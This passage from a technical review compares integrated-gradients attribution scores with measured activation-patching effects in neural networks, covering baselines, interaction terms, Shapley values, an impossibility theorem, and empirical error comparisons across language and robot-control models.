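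Comparing IG with the size of the change alone shows how much the gradient adds in practice. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) made this comparison while studying how a user's suggestion influences a reasoning model. Each prompt contained a person's account of an ethical dispute and the question of whether that person was in the wrong. One version of each prompt also suggested that the answer was yes.

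Im and colleagues kept the model's written response fixed and compared its next-token predictions under the two prompts. They then trained a small network to add a vector, called an edit, to the residual stream at each token in a middle layer. The edits were meant to make the predictions under one prompt match those under the other. They measured the remaining mismatch as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and used IG, with 16 steps from no edits to full edits, to give each edit a score for its share of the reduction in this divergence. To check the scores, they set one edit to zero, left the others in place, and measured how the divergence changed.

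An edit is the activation difference at its token, so its length can serve as a score without a gradient. Im and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects over ten edits in each response, and the table gives the median.

| Model | IG | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

IG did better than length in both models, so its gradients carried some information about the effects. But length alone came fairly close in the DeepSeek model. The sample also favours IG, because five of the ten edits were chosen for having the largest IG scores and the other five were chosen at random. IG's correlation was lower when Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses per model, and they suspect that noise dominated among the many tokens with small scores. Length is also a weak baseline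 because it is never negative, so it can't distinguish a helpful edit from an equally long harmful one.

Im and colleagues also tried RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it treats parts of the network as linear. Its median correlations were 0.18 and 0.16. The endpoint may partly explain these low values, because they took RelP's gradient with no edits applied, but their check removed one edit from a run that contained all the others.

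The largest IG scores often fell on whitespace, punctuation and the words of the question. Im and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter in the original model by patching its own activations there, without the trained edits. Patching the question, whitespace and punctuation together recovered 16.2% of the divergence in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the groups they tested, patching recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. The high scores therefore fell on tokens that matter in the original model, but the test covered groups of tokens, so it doesn't show how accurate any single score is.

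### Choosing a baseline

For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image. The scores then divide up the output itself, and a reader can ignore the baseline. This advice does not carry over to matched prompts. The counterfactual agreement prompt has a metric of −3.48, which is useful because the scores then divide up the contrast between singular and plural. A near-zero metric also does not guarantee a sensible internal baseline, since wiping out the output logits would bring the metric to zero too.

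The additive example shows what different baselines do to the same two components:

| Baseline | Score of a₁ | Score of a₂ | Effect that each score equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11 | 1 | Setting the component to zero |
| Counterfactual activation | 1 | 1 | Giving it the counterfactual value |
| Mean activation of the two runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | Giving it the mean value |
| Each run in turn, with the scores averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | Giving it a value from a randomly chosen run |

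The last two rows agree only because the metric is linear. Suppose the metric is a² instead, and a is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the other. The mean activation is then 0, and IG starting from the mean gives 1. IG starting from either run's activation gives 0, so the averaged score is 0. Replacing a component's activation with its mean can therefore have a large effect even when replacing it with values from real runs has none.

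Expected gradients uses this kind of averaging, with baselines drawn from the training data. The scores then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows for random baselines generally. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary baseline, but it needs a separate path for each baseline. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) instead starts with a broad distribution based on the data and gradually narrows it around the input. The scores sum to the change in the average output.

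Kamalov and colleagues draw their baselines from the straight path itself. They show that averaging over these baselines is the same as giving later gradients more weight, so the calculation needs only one path. If the baselines are evenly spread, noise that is independent from point to point contributes a third as much variance as in ordinary IG. But the scores now sum to the output minus its average along the path. Between the two runs, a₁ and a₂ would each score 0.5, half the interchange effect. The ranking doesn't change in this linear case, but the scores can't be read as effect sizes.

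With a mean baseline, the choice of what to average over matters. Dhawan's averages were taken over the same movie and still contained information about it. In 16 of 20 cases, a search found a small set of connections (median size 4.5) that appeared to reproduce the network's behaviour when these averages replaced all other signals. In 13 of those 16, the set contained no route from the light-sensing cells to the part of the network that reports motion, so the averages had supplied the information. In a language model, replacing an activation with its average over the tokens of the same prompt could leak information in the same way.

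The available data sometimes limit the choice of baseline. Arora and colleagues used a zero baseline when they had no matched second prompt, then tested the selected neurons by replacing all the others with their means. The scores and the test therefore used different endpoints. This mismatch did not determine their overall comparison of methods, which came out the same when they repeated the test with zeros.

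Scores computed from different baselines are not interchangeable, because they can rank components differently. In flyvis, an average of only 6.6 of the top 20 connections for the first metric, and 5.3 for the second, were in the top 20 under all three kinds of replacement: zero, held-out-mean and counterfactual. Dhawan considers none of the three wrong, because each corresponds to a legitimate question, and attributes most of the disagreement to scores built for a different intervention. This is correct for the additive example, where the metric loses exactly 11 when a₁ is zero. But a researcher who wants to know which components carry the difference between singular and plural needs counterfactual replacement, and a score that correctly gives the effect of zeroing can point to the wrong component.

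### Tests for endpoint tracking

The simplest test is to change the baseline and recompute the scores. In the additive example, changing the baseline from zero to the counterfactual activation lowers a₁'s score from 11 to 1 and leaves a₂'s at 1, which shows how much of a₁'s score came from its constant part. Scores can change without being wrong, because the effect of the corresponding replacement may change too. Dhawan's comparison is more informative because it checks each set of scores against the measured effects of each replacement. Most networks have too many components to measure them all, but a random sample is enough to check whether the scores agree best with the replacement they were meant to estimate.

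A second test ranks the components by the size of their activation difference alone. If this ranking predicts the measured effects as well as IG does, the gradients add nothing useful. The sample of components should not depend on their IG scores, because that would give IG the advantage it had in Im and colleagues' comparison. A researcher can also shuffle the average gradients among the components while each keeps its own activation difference. If the IG ranking hardly changes, as with the differences of 5, 1 and 0.2 above, the activation differences determine it.

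The third test keeps the endpoints fixed and changes either the function between them or the path. Murphy and Shrestha used a function of two inputs with a localised bump, which they moved around a circle, always far from the point whose output they were explaining. The IG scores at that point changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline. Their method, which averages over distributions, showed a weaker version of the same effect. One can also keep the function and change the path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, uses a path that follows causal dependencies between the inputs.

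Sarpong and Commey note that a disagreement between two paths is not necessarily an error. But an interchange effect depends only on the two activations and the run that receives the replacement, so if two paths give a component different scores, at most one of the scores can equal its effect.

Agreement between paths is weaker evidence. In the additive example, every path from zero gives 11 and 1, so trying other paths would make the scores look reliable. Only changing the baseline would show that they measure the wrong thing.

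## Why a share of the output change can differ from an interchange effect

A component's IG score can differ from its interchange effect even when the integration is exact and the path runs between the same two states that the experiment exchanges, because the other components also change along a joint path. Nguyen argues that an attribution has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and which features can receive credit. IG-activations and activation patching can agree on all of these except what stays fixed.

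### The argument for the proxy

The case for reading a share as a causal effect runs as follows:

1. Changing a layer's activations from their counterfactual to their clean values changes the metric by some total amount.
2. Integrated gradients divides that total among the layer's components without remainder.
3. Therefore, each component's share is its causal effect.

Both premises are true of IG-activations. The first describes the interchange effect of the whole layer, and the second is completeness. But the conclusion also requires the components' separate effects to add up to the layer's effect, and interchange effects need not do so. In the AND gate, the two removal effects add up to 2 and the two restoration effects to 0, although the metric changes by 1. *Causal Integrated Gradients* compares attributions with effects calculated from a known causal model, but it compares only the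 feature rankings, not the values, because those effects need not satisfy completeness.

The missing premise holds if the components do not interact. Each component then has the same effect regardless of the others' values, so its share, its removal effect and its restoration effect are all equal.

### The quadratic case

A quadratic metric is the simplest one with interactions, and it shows exactly how large the discrepancy is. Assume that the prompt affects the metric only through the layer in question, as with the residual stream at all token positions. The same function then turns the layer's activations into the metric in both runs. (If information bypasses the layer, the derivation still holds within the clean run, but "restoration" then means restoring one component after giving the whole layer its counterfactual values.)

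Let d_i be the activation difference of component i, its clean value minus its counterfactual value. If we start from the counterfactual state and move each component by δ_i, the metric changes by

Σ_i b_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j.

Here b_i is the gradient for component i at the counterfactual state, and H_ij is how much that gradient changes when component j moves by one unit.

Restoration moves component i by d_i and leaves the others where they are, so every product with another component is zero:

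restoration_i = b_i d_i + ½ H_ii d_i².

Removal starts with every component at its clean value and takes away the movement of component i. This also removes each product that involves i:

removal_i = b_i d_i + ½ H_ii d_i² + C_i, where C_i = Σ_{j≠i} H_ij d_i d_j.

C_i is the sum of the cross terms, and its factor of ½ has gone because each pair occurs twice in the double sum. On the joint path, every component has covered a fraction α of its distance, so the gradient for component i is b_i + α Σ_j H_ij d_j. The average of α is ½, which gives

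IG_i = b_i d_i + ½ H_ii d_i² + ½ C_i.

For a quadratic metric, the IG score is therefore the mean of the restoration and removal effects, and it equals both when they agree. Otherwise, it differs from each by half of C_i, the sum of the cross terms. A researcher can measure C_i by subtracting the restoration effect from the removal effect.

The curvature in a component's own direction, H_ii, causes no error in IG, but it does in attribution patching. Attribution patching's estimate from the clean gradient is b_i d_i + H_ii d_i² + C_i, which includes the cross terms in full but overstates the removal effect by ½ H_ii d_i². It therefore estimates the removal effect better than joint-path IG if H_ii d_i² is smaller in magnitude than C_i, and worse if it is larger. This may be one reason attribution patching outranked joint-path IG in Dhawan's fly network.

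### Components that need each other, and components that replace each other

The table gives the scores of x₁ for three metrics when x₁ and x₂ both go from 0 to 1. By symmetry, x₂ has the same scores.

| Metric | Sum of cross terms | Restoration | Removal | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

IG gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1/2 each for an AND gate, an OR gate, and a metric where each component independently contributes half of the output. Removing x₁ would destroy the behaviour in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and halve it in the third, so a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which effect removal would have.

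Real backups usually compensate only in part. Suppose x₁ is the output of a head, x₂ is a signal in the same layer, and a later backup head uses x₂ to replace 70% of x₁'s contribution when x₁ is missing. The metric is then x₁ + 0.7(1 − x₁)x₂. For x₁, the restoration effect is 1, the removal effect is 0.3, and the IG score is 0.65. For x₂, the restoration effect is 0.7, the removal effect is 0 because the backup does nothing while the first head works, and the IG score is 0.35. The two IG scores add up to the full change of 1, but x₁'s score is more than twice the effect of removing it.

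Interactions can also change how components rank. If the metric is x₁x₂ + 0.7x₃ and all three components go from 0 to 1, IG ranks x₃ first, with 0.7 against 0.5 for each of the others. Restoration also ranks x₃ first, with 0.7 against 0, but removal ranks it last, with 0.7 against 1.

### Beyond quadratic metrics

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends this comparison to functions with interactions of any order. It expands the output in a Taylor series around the baseline and separates the terms that involve one variable from those that involve several. Removal gives a variable the full value of each interaction it takes part in. IG gives it a share proportional to its exponent, as in the earlier rule for products of powers. The paper does not discuss restoration, which gives the variable nothing from any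 interaction because the other variables are still at their baseline values.

When a term has three or more variables, or unequal exponents, IG is no longer the mean of the removal and restoration effects. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) works through an example with the term x₁x₂x₃². IG assigns half of this term to x₃ and a quarter each to x₁ and x₂. If all three variables go from 0 to 1, each has a removal effect of 1 and a restoration effect of 0, but IG ranks x₃ above x₁ and x₂.

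The score can even lie outside the range between the two effects. Consider x₁x₂(1 − x₃), again with every component going from 0 to 1. The metric is 0 at both ends, and the restoration and removal effects of x₁ are both 0. Its IG score is 1/6, because x₁ affects the output partway along the path, when x₂ has risen and x₃ has not yet blocked the output. If x₃ blocks slightly more strongly, as in x₁x₂(1 − 1.2x₃), the removal effect of x₁ is −0.2 but its IG score is +0.1. So when the two measured effects agree, the IG score is guaranteed to be accurate only in the quadratic case.

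Deng and colleagues consider it a fault that removal effects credit each variable with the whole of any interaction it takes part in. In their example, a classifier scores a scene as a study room by 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. Removing the book lowers the score by 5, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. These effects add up to 9, although the score is only 5, because the interaction of 2 is counted three times. Deng and colleagues require an interaction to be divided exactly once among the variables involved, and IG meets this requirement by giving the book 3⅔ and the other two objects ⅔ each. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it gives the wrong answer for the effect of an intervention, since removing the book lowers the score by 5 rather than 3⅔.

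### Shapley values and Aumann–Shapley values

The Shapley–Shubik method divides credit another way, by assigning each component its Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Let g(T) be the metric when the components in a set T have their clean values and the rest have their counterfactual values. Adding component i to T changes the metric by g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T). The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all orders in which the components can be switched from counterfactual to clean values, where T is the set of components switched before i.

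The restoration effect is the contribution when T is empty, and the removal effect is the contribution when T contains every other component. With two components, these are the only contexts and they are equally likely, so the Shapley value is always the mean of the two effects. With more components, other contexts enter the average:

| Metric | Component | Restoration | Removal | Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
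| x₁²x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| x₁²x₂ | x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | Any | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x₁x₂(1 − x₃) | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| x₁x₂(1 − x₃) | x₃ | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

In the fourth row, x₁ changes the metric only if x₂ has already switched and x₃ has not, which happens in one of the six orders. Neither interchange experiment tests x₁ under that condition.

The Aumann–Shapley value has the same formula as IG. It is the limit of the Shapley value as we cut each component's change into smaller and smaller pieces and let the pieces switch in a random order. With many small pieces, when some fraction of all the pieces has switched, about the same fraction of each component's pieces has switched, so the state stays near the straight line. For x₁²x₂, the Shapley value of x₁ is 1/2 when each component switches as a whole and 7/12 when each switches in two equal pieces,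 and it approaches 2/3 as the pieces get smaller. For quadratic metrics, cutting the changes into pieces makes no difference, because both methods divide each product of two components equally.

Janzing and colleagues interpret this averaging causally. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, so each g(T) is the result of an intervention that sets the components in T. Each contribution in the average is therefore a causal effect, and in a sense so is the Shapley value. But the Shapley value averages over many possible experiments, while an interchange effect is the result of one of them. A researcher who intends to remove one component from an otherwise intact network needs the result of that specific experiment.

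No single number per component can describe all the contexts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that a complete causal account of n components requires interventions on every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. This is 256 for the eight heads in one layer of pythia-1b, and over a million for 20 components. Testing a particular pair is much cheaper. Deng and colleagues prove that their interaction terms equal the Harsanyi dividend, which for two components is

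g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither).

The interaction term is +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. Four forward passes are enough to compute it and so distinguish the two gates, which get identical IG scores.

### Adding scores across layers

So far, all the components have been in the same layer. When components are in successive layers, adding their scores can count the same effect more than once, because an early component may act through a later one. In the earlier example of a network that squares its input, the metric changes by 8, and the whole state has a score of 8 at each of four depths. Each score is correct, but they add up to 32 because the same change passes through every layer.

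The residual stream makes the double counting harder to see. Suppose a head writes y, a later neuron copies it as z = y, and the metric is y + z. Changing y from 0 to 1 raises the metric by 2, so the interchange effect of y is 2, of which 1 reaches the output directly and 1 passes through z. The interchange effect of z is 1, so the two effects add up to 3. The part that passes through z is counted twice, even though the metric is linear and the single-component integrals are exact.

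One way to avoid double counting is to count only the part of each component's effect that does not pass through another scored component, which gives 1 to y and 1 to z. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which works on input features with known causal relations, credits a variable only with the part of its change that its causes do not explain. Here z copies y, so z would get 0 and y would get 2. Both divisions give the correct total, but z's share in the second is not its interchange effect, because overwriting z would change the metric by 1.

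### The causal reading of integrated gradients

None of this means that IG is merely correlational. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show how to read it causally. A partial derivative is the limit of

[F(the state with neuron i raised by ε) − F(the state)] / ε

as ε becomes small. The numerator is the causal effect of raising the neuron by ε with everything else in that state fixed. The integral in IG therefore averages such effects along the path.

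This average combines the effects of small changes made at many different states, whereas an interchange effect is the effect of one large change made at a single state. In the AND gate, small changes to x₁ have an average effect of 1/2 per unit, but no complete swap of x₁ changes the output by 1/2. The causal reading therefore supports the claim that IG measures something causal, but not that it measures the interchange effect.

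Geiger and colleagues also present a network that adds four integers, in which IG gives two neurons the same score although they compute different sums. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one neuron computes 3 + 4 = 7, another computes 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. With a baseline of zero, both neurons score 7. They stress that this is a limit on what one number per neuron can express, rather than a flaw in IG.

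The network is linear, so the example involves no interactions. Setting either neuron to zero also lowers the output by 7, so that interchange experiment can't distinguish the neurons either. The input (1, 1, 5, 2) provides a counterfactual that can, because it changes the first neuron's value to 2 and leaves the second's at 7. Swapping in the first neuron's new value lowers the output from 14 to 9, while swapping in the second's changes nothing. IG with these activations as its baseline also gives 5 and 0, so either method can distinguish the neurons when the counterfactual is varied.

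They compared the two approaches on a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The model was about 88% accurate. They wrote down a causal model of how a logical procedure would solve the task, with variables such as the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Using 1,000 examples, they swapped internal representations between all one million ordered pairs and checked whether the output changed as the causal model predicted.

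To test IG, Geiger and colleagues used sentence pairs that differed at one position and compared the attribution there with the attribution at a randomly chosen position where the sentences matched. The scores differed clearly (p < 0.00001), and attributions were positive on average where the sentences differed. They also report that attributions were large at locations where swaps succeeded and small at the others.

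This is encouraging but limited evidence for the proxy. The IG comparison covered only the first layer, because in later layers the attribution concentrated on the token used for classification. It showed that the scores identify broadly the right positions, but not that they match the size of any effect. The swaps also provide evidence about which information a representation carries, because a swap succeeds if the output becomes what the causal model predicts. A large IG score does not indicate what that information is.

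### What the impossibility theorem covers

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is narrower than a general proof that IG cannot stand in for an intervention. It concerns an input x, one feature j, and an interval around x_j. There are two hypotheses about how the model's output varies as the feature moves within this interval, for example that it rises or that it falls. A user sees only the attributions and chooses between the hypotheses by any rule, possibly a random one.

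The specificity of the rule is its probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all models that fit it. The sensitivity is its probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, again in the worst case. For every attribution method that is complete and linear, the theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Shares assigned by coin toss, without looking at the model, can still sum to 1. "Linear" here requires only that, if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

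The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary throughout the interval and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline must lie at least partly in the region beyond. A single baseline point, as in ordinary IG, must therefore lie outside the interval. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

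The proof generalises the earlier pair of functions F and G, which had the same attribution but opposite slopes near x. It constructs a model for each hypothesis, then changes the model's slope outside the interval. This changes the output at the baseline and therefore, by completeness, the score. The score can be set to any value this way without changing the model's behaviour near x.

The theorem's counterexamples are sums of one-feature functions, so they contain no interactions, and their IG scores exactly equal their interchange effects when the endpoints match. A user who measured the interchange effects directly would therefore get the same numbers and face the same difficulty. Interactions can make the two differ, but that is a separate problem.

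The theorem does not rule out useful inferences about linear models, for which most attribution methods recover the correct answer. It also does not cover the version of the Shapley value that uses conditional distributions, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that version. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models, so it does not show that IG fails on a particular trained network, since training may exclude the functions that produce the worst case.

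Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training provides such help by retraining ten networks on each of eight datasets and testing 20 inputs per network. IG, with 20 integration steps, stayed close to chance on almost all tasks. They also found that IG can fail in a very small class of models, ax^n − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For x = 1 and a suitable baseline distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope in at least a quarter of cases.

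Arora, Acharya and colleagues defend their method against the theorem. The method learns an ordering of a network's components by training masks that blend each component's activation between its two values. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep and adjusts the scores to preserve the network's original behaviour as well as possible. They argue that the theorem does not apply because only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. They also argue that the method optimises the user's task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

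The second reply is stronger. Giving up a fixed total takes a method outside the theorem, but it does not supply the missing information. Using only the ranking of ordinary IG scores would not help either, because the theorem covers every rule based on those scores. Direct optimisation does add information, because it runs the network with many combinations of components partly replaced. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected result is a form of IG with its scores centred. Later steps give the components different masks at the same budget, so the components no longer change at the same rate, and the method can respond to interactions that a single straight path averages away.

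Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to test directly whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test has no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Measuring an interchange effect takes a single forward pass because it concerns one specified replacement.

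## Agreement with measured effects, component by component

In a trained network, a score may be close to the interchange effect even if the two are not guaranteed to be equal. Researchers have compared first-order estimates, single-component IG and joint-path IG with measured effects. Most of the large comparisons test first-order estimates or single-component IG, and good agreement for either does not show that the joint-path scores common in circuit studies are also accurate.

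### Three measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and the measured effects follow a straight line. It ignores any scale factor that all the scores share, and one very large effect can determine most of its value. Rank correlation compares only the order. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau is the fraction of component pairs the scores order correctly minus the fraction they order incorrectly.

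*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the size of the errors instead. Its top-5 relative error is the mean absolute error of the scores for the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of the measured effects.

Suppose six components have measured effects of 100, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how four sets of scores would perform.

| Scores, in the same order | Pearson | Spearman | Top-5 relative error |
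|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 100, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2% |
| 100, 4, 3, 2, 1, 50 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0% |

In the first row, every score is ten times too small, which affects neither correlation. In the third row, the scores reverse the order of the five smaller components, but the dominant component is so large that this barely affects Pearson correlation or top-5 error. In the last row, a component with no effect has a score of 50. This doesn't change top-5 error, which covers only the five components with the largest effects.

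Kramár and colleagues chose a measure that better reflects how researchers use the scores. They counted the forward passes a researcher needs to find the most important components when measuring components in order of estimated effect. An inflated score wastes one pass, but if an important component is ranked 10,000th, the researcher may run 9,999 passes on other components before reaching it.

### First-order estimates

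Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching's worst misses had two causes, the saturated attention described earlier and cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, 20 times too small.

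The proposed remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, so the average can no longer be close to zero. The average is useful for deciding what to measure, but it does not estimate the size of the effect.

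Cancellation accounts for only some of the misses that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B. In two of the three most prominent cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect from cancellation. The third component had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

AtP*, which combines GradDrop with the attention fix, is still a first-order method because it takes all its gradients in the clean run. By contrast, the improvement that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M is evidence about joint-path IG. The fly-network and edit studies also tested joint-path IG, and they found only moderate agreement.

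More recent work shows how much first-order agreement can vary between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction in five ways, including replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" for "right", and deleting the text. They scored the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements. The metric was the training loss, a squared error between the model's prediction and a target derived from a recorded demonstration.

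For selected layers, they also measured the restoration effect and compared it with attribution patching:

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without the directional changes | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 differs significantly from zero. The worst errors came from directional changes. In four layers, restoring the original activation lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.35, but attribution patching predicted a rise of 0.0002 to 0.0013, which has the wrong sign and is at least 38 times too small. Leaving out these cases improved the ranking somewhat but hardly changed the Pearson correlation, so directional changes were not the only problem.

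Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear interactions accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output, and that directional changes may push some layers past a threshold. They did not test these explanations. They also used the attribution results to choose which layers to measure, so their comparison may leave out layers that attribution patching wrongly scored near zero.

### An agreement that completeness guarantees

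*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, discussed earlier for its small bracket-matching networks, also includes a test on Pythia-70m. On eight sequences of 128 tokens, it measures the effect of replacing each of the model's six blocks with its mean. Attribution patching had a Pearson correlation of 0.05 with these effects, and single-component IG with 32 steps had a correlation of 0.98.

The high IG correlation, 0.98, follows from completeness, as the paper itself stresses. It therefore checks only the numerical integration and is not evidence that anyone has correctly identified the network's mechanism. Perfect integration would give a correlation of 1, and 0.98 is just below the paper's threshold of 0.99 for predicted patching effects.

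The bracket-matching networks allowed a harder test. After the internal coordinates of networks trained from different random seeds were aligned, IG scores from one network were used to predict measured effects in the others. This prediction could fail because no mathematical identity connects one network's scores with another's effects. It did fail, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

The correlation of 0.05 for attribution patching is also weak evidence, because it comes from only six blocks and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.83. The size of the error is clearer evidence, since the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small.

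The paper attributes this to training, which leaves the gradient small and noisy near a minimum of the loss. We can make the argument more precise for an experiment that replaces a block's output with its mean, which amounts to removing the output and adding a constant vector. To first order, removing the output is like scaling down the block's final weights, and adding a constant is like changing a bias. Training has adjusted both until small changes no longer alter the average loss. The first-order estimate will therefore be close to zero on average over data like the training data, whatever the true effect.

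This argument applies when the metric is the training loss, but not when it is a logit difference, which training did not minimise. It may help explain the poor result for π0.5, but it can't be the whole explanation, since attribution patching worked well for GR00T N1.7 with the same kind of loss.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang ran a broader comparison on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task was indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt swapped a name. Another task was factual recall, where they replaced one token in the prompt with a random token. In the greater-than task, the model should complete a sentence about how long a war lasted with an end year later than the start year. The metric was the log-probability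 of the correct next token.

Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor series. Let δ be the replacement activation minus the original one, g the gradient at the original activation, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives there. Then

change in metric ≈ g · δ + ½ δ · (Hδ).

The first term is attribution patching. The second allows for the gradient changing at a constant rate along the path. Differentiating g · δ in a second backward pass gives Hδ without constructing the whole matrix.

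H includes curvature from the whole network after the patched component. The local curvature, that of the neuron's own activation function, takes almost no compute but is a poor substitute. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

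The second-order estimate can also be worse than the first-order one when the change is large. Suppose the metric is e^(−3t) and t goes from 0 to 1. The true change is −0.95. Attribution patching gives −3, and the second-order correction adds 4.5, giving +1.5, which has the wrong sign. Splitting the path into five equal parts and applying the second-order formula to each gives a total of −0.88. Zhang and Wang call this multi-step HVP, after the Hessian-vector product Hδ. With K parts, its error on a smooth function falls as 1/K².

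The table gives the top-5 relative error for some of the comparisons. IG here means single-component IG. The five-part correction and ten-step IG both use ten backward passes per head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one part | Second-order, five parts | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
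| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On GPT-2's IOI task, both IG and the five-part correction removed most of attribution patching's error. One head had a measured effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who measured only the 20 heads ranked highest by attribution patching would have missed it. The one-part correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

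The one-part correction cut the top-5 error for GPT-2 on IOI by a third but hardly changed the overall ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.568 with attribution patching and 0.567 after the correction. Attribution patching ranked heads better on Gemma-2-2B's factual recall than on GPT-2's IOI task, but its effect sizes were much less accurate. Its tau on factual recall was 0.719, which means about 86% of head pairs were in the right order, and its top-5 error was 51.71%.

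The overshoot from the e^(−3t) example also appears on Pythia-410M's IOI task, where the one-part correction more than doubled the error and splitting the path brought it back down. Zhang and Wang say the five-part correction beats IG on this task with 3.5 times less compute, because its error is 18.03%, compared with 18.47% for IG with 35 steps. But IG with ten steps had an error of 17.26%, so the saving comes from comparing against an IG setting that uses more compute and is less accurate. With equal compute, they found no significant difference on seven of nine tasks and an advantage for the correction on the other two, IOI on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

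Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to decide which estimates to distrust. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

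The ratio can save compute only when researchers use it to decide which components receive the multi-part correction. It was proposed as a way to save compute by correcting only the flagged components, but it contains the second-order term. Once a researcher has calculated the ratio, applying the one-part correction to every component takes only an addition.

### The cost of correcting one component

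Any correction that treats heads one at a time should be compared with direct measurement, which takes one forward pass per head. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step IG on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. Ten steps take about 30 times as much compute as one forward pass, so measuring every head directly would take less than one GPU-day. Even the one-part correction, which needs one forward and two backward passes per head, takes more compute than direct measurement.

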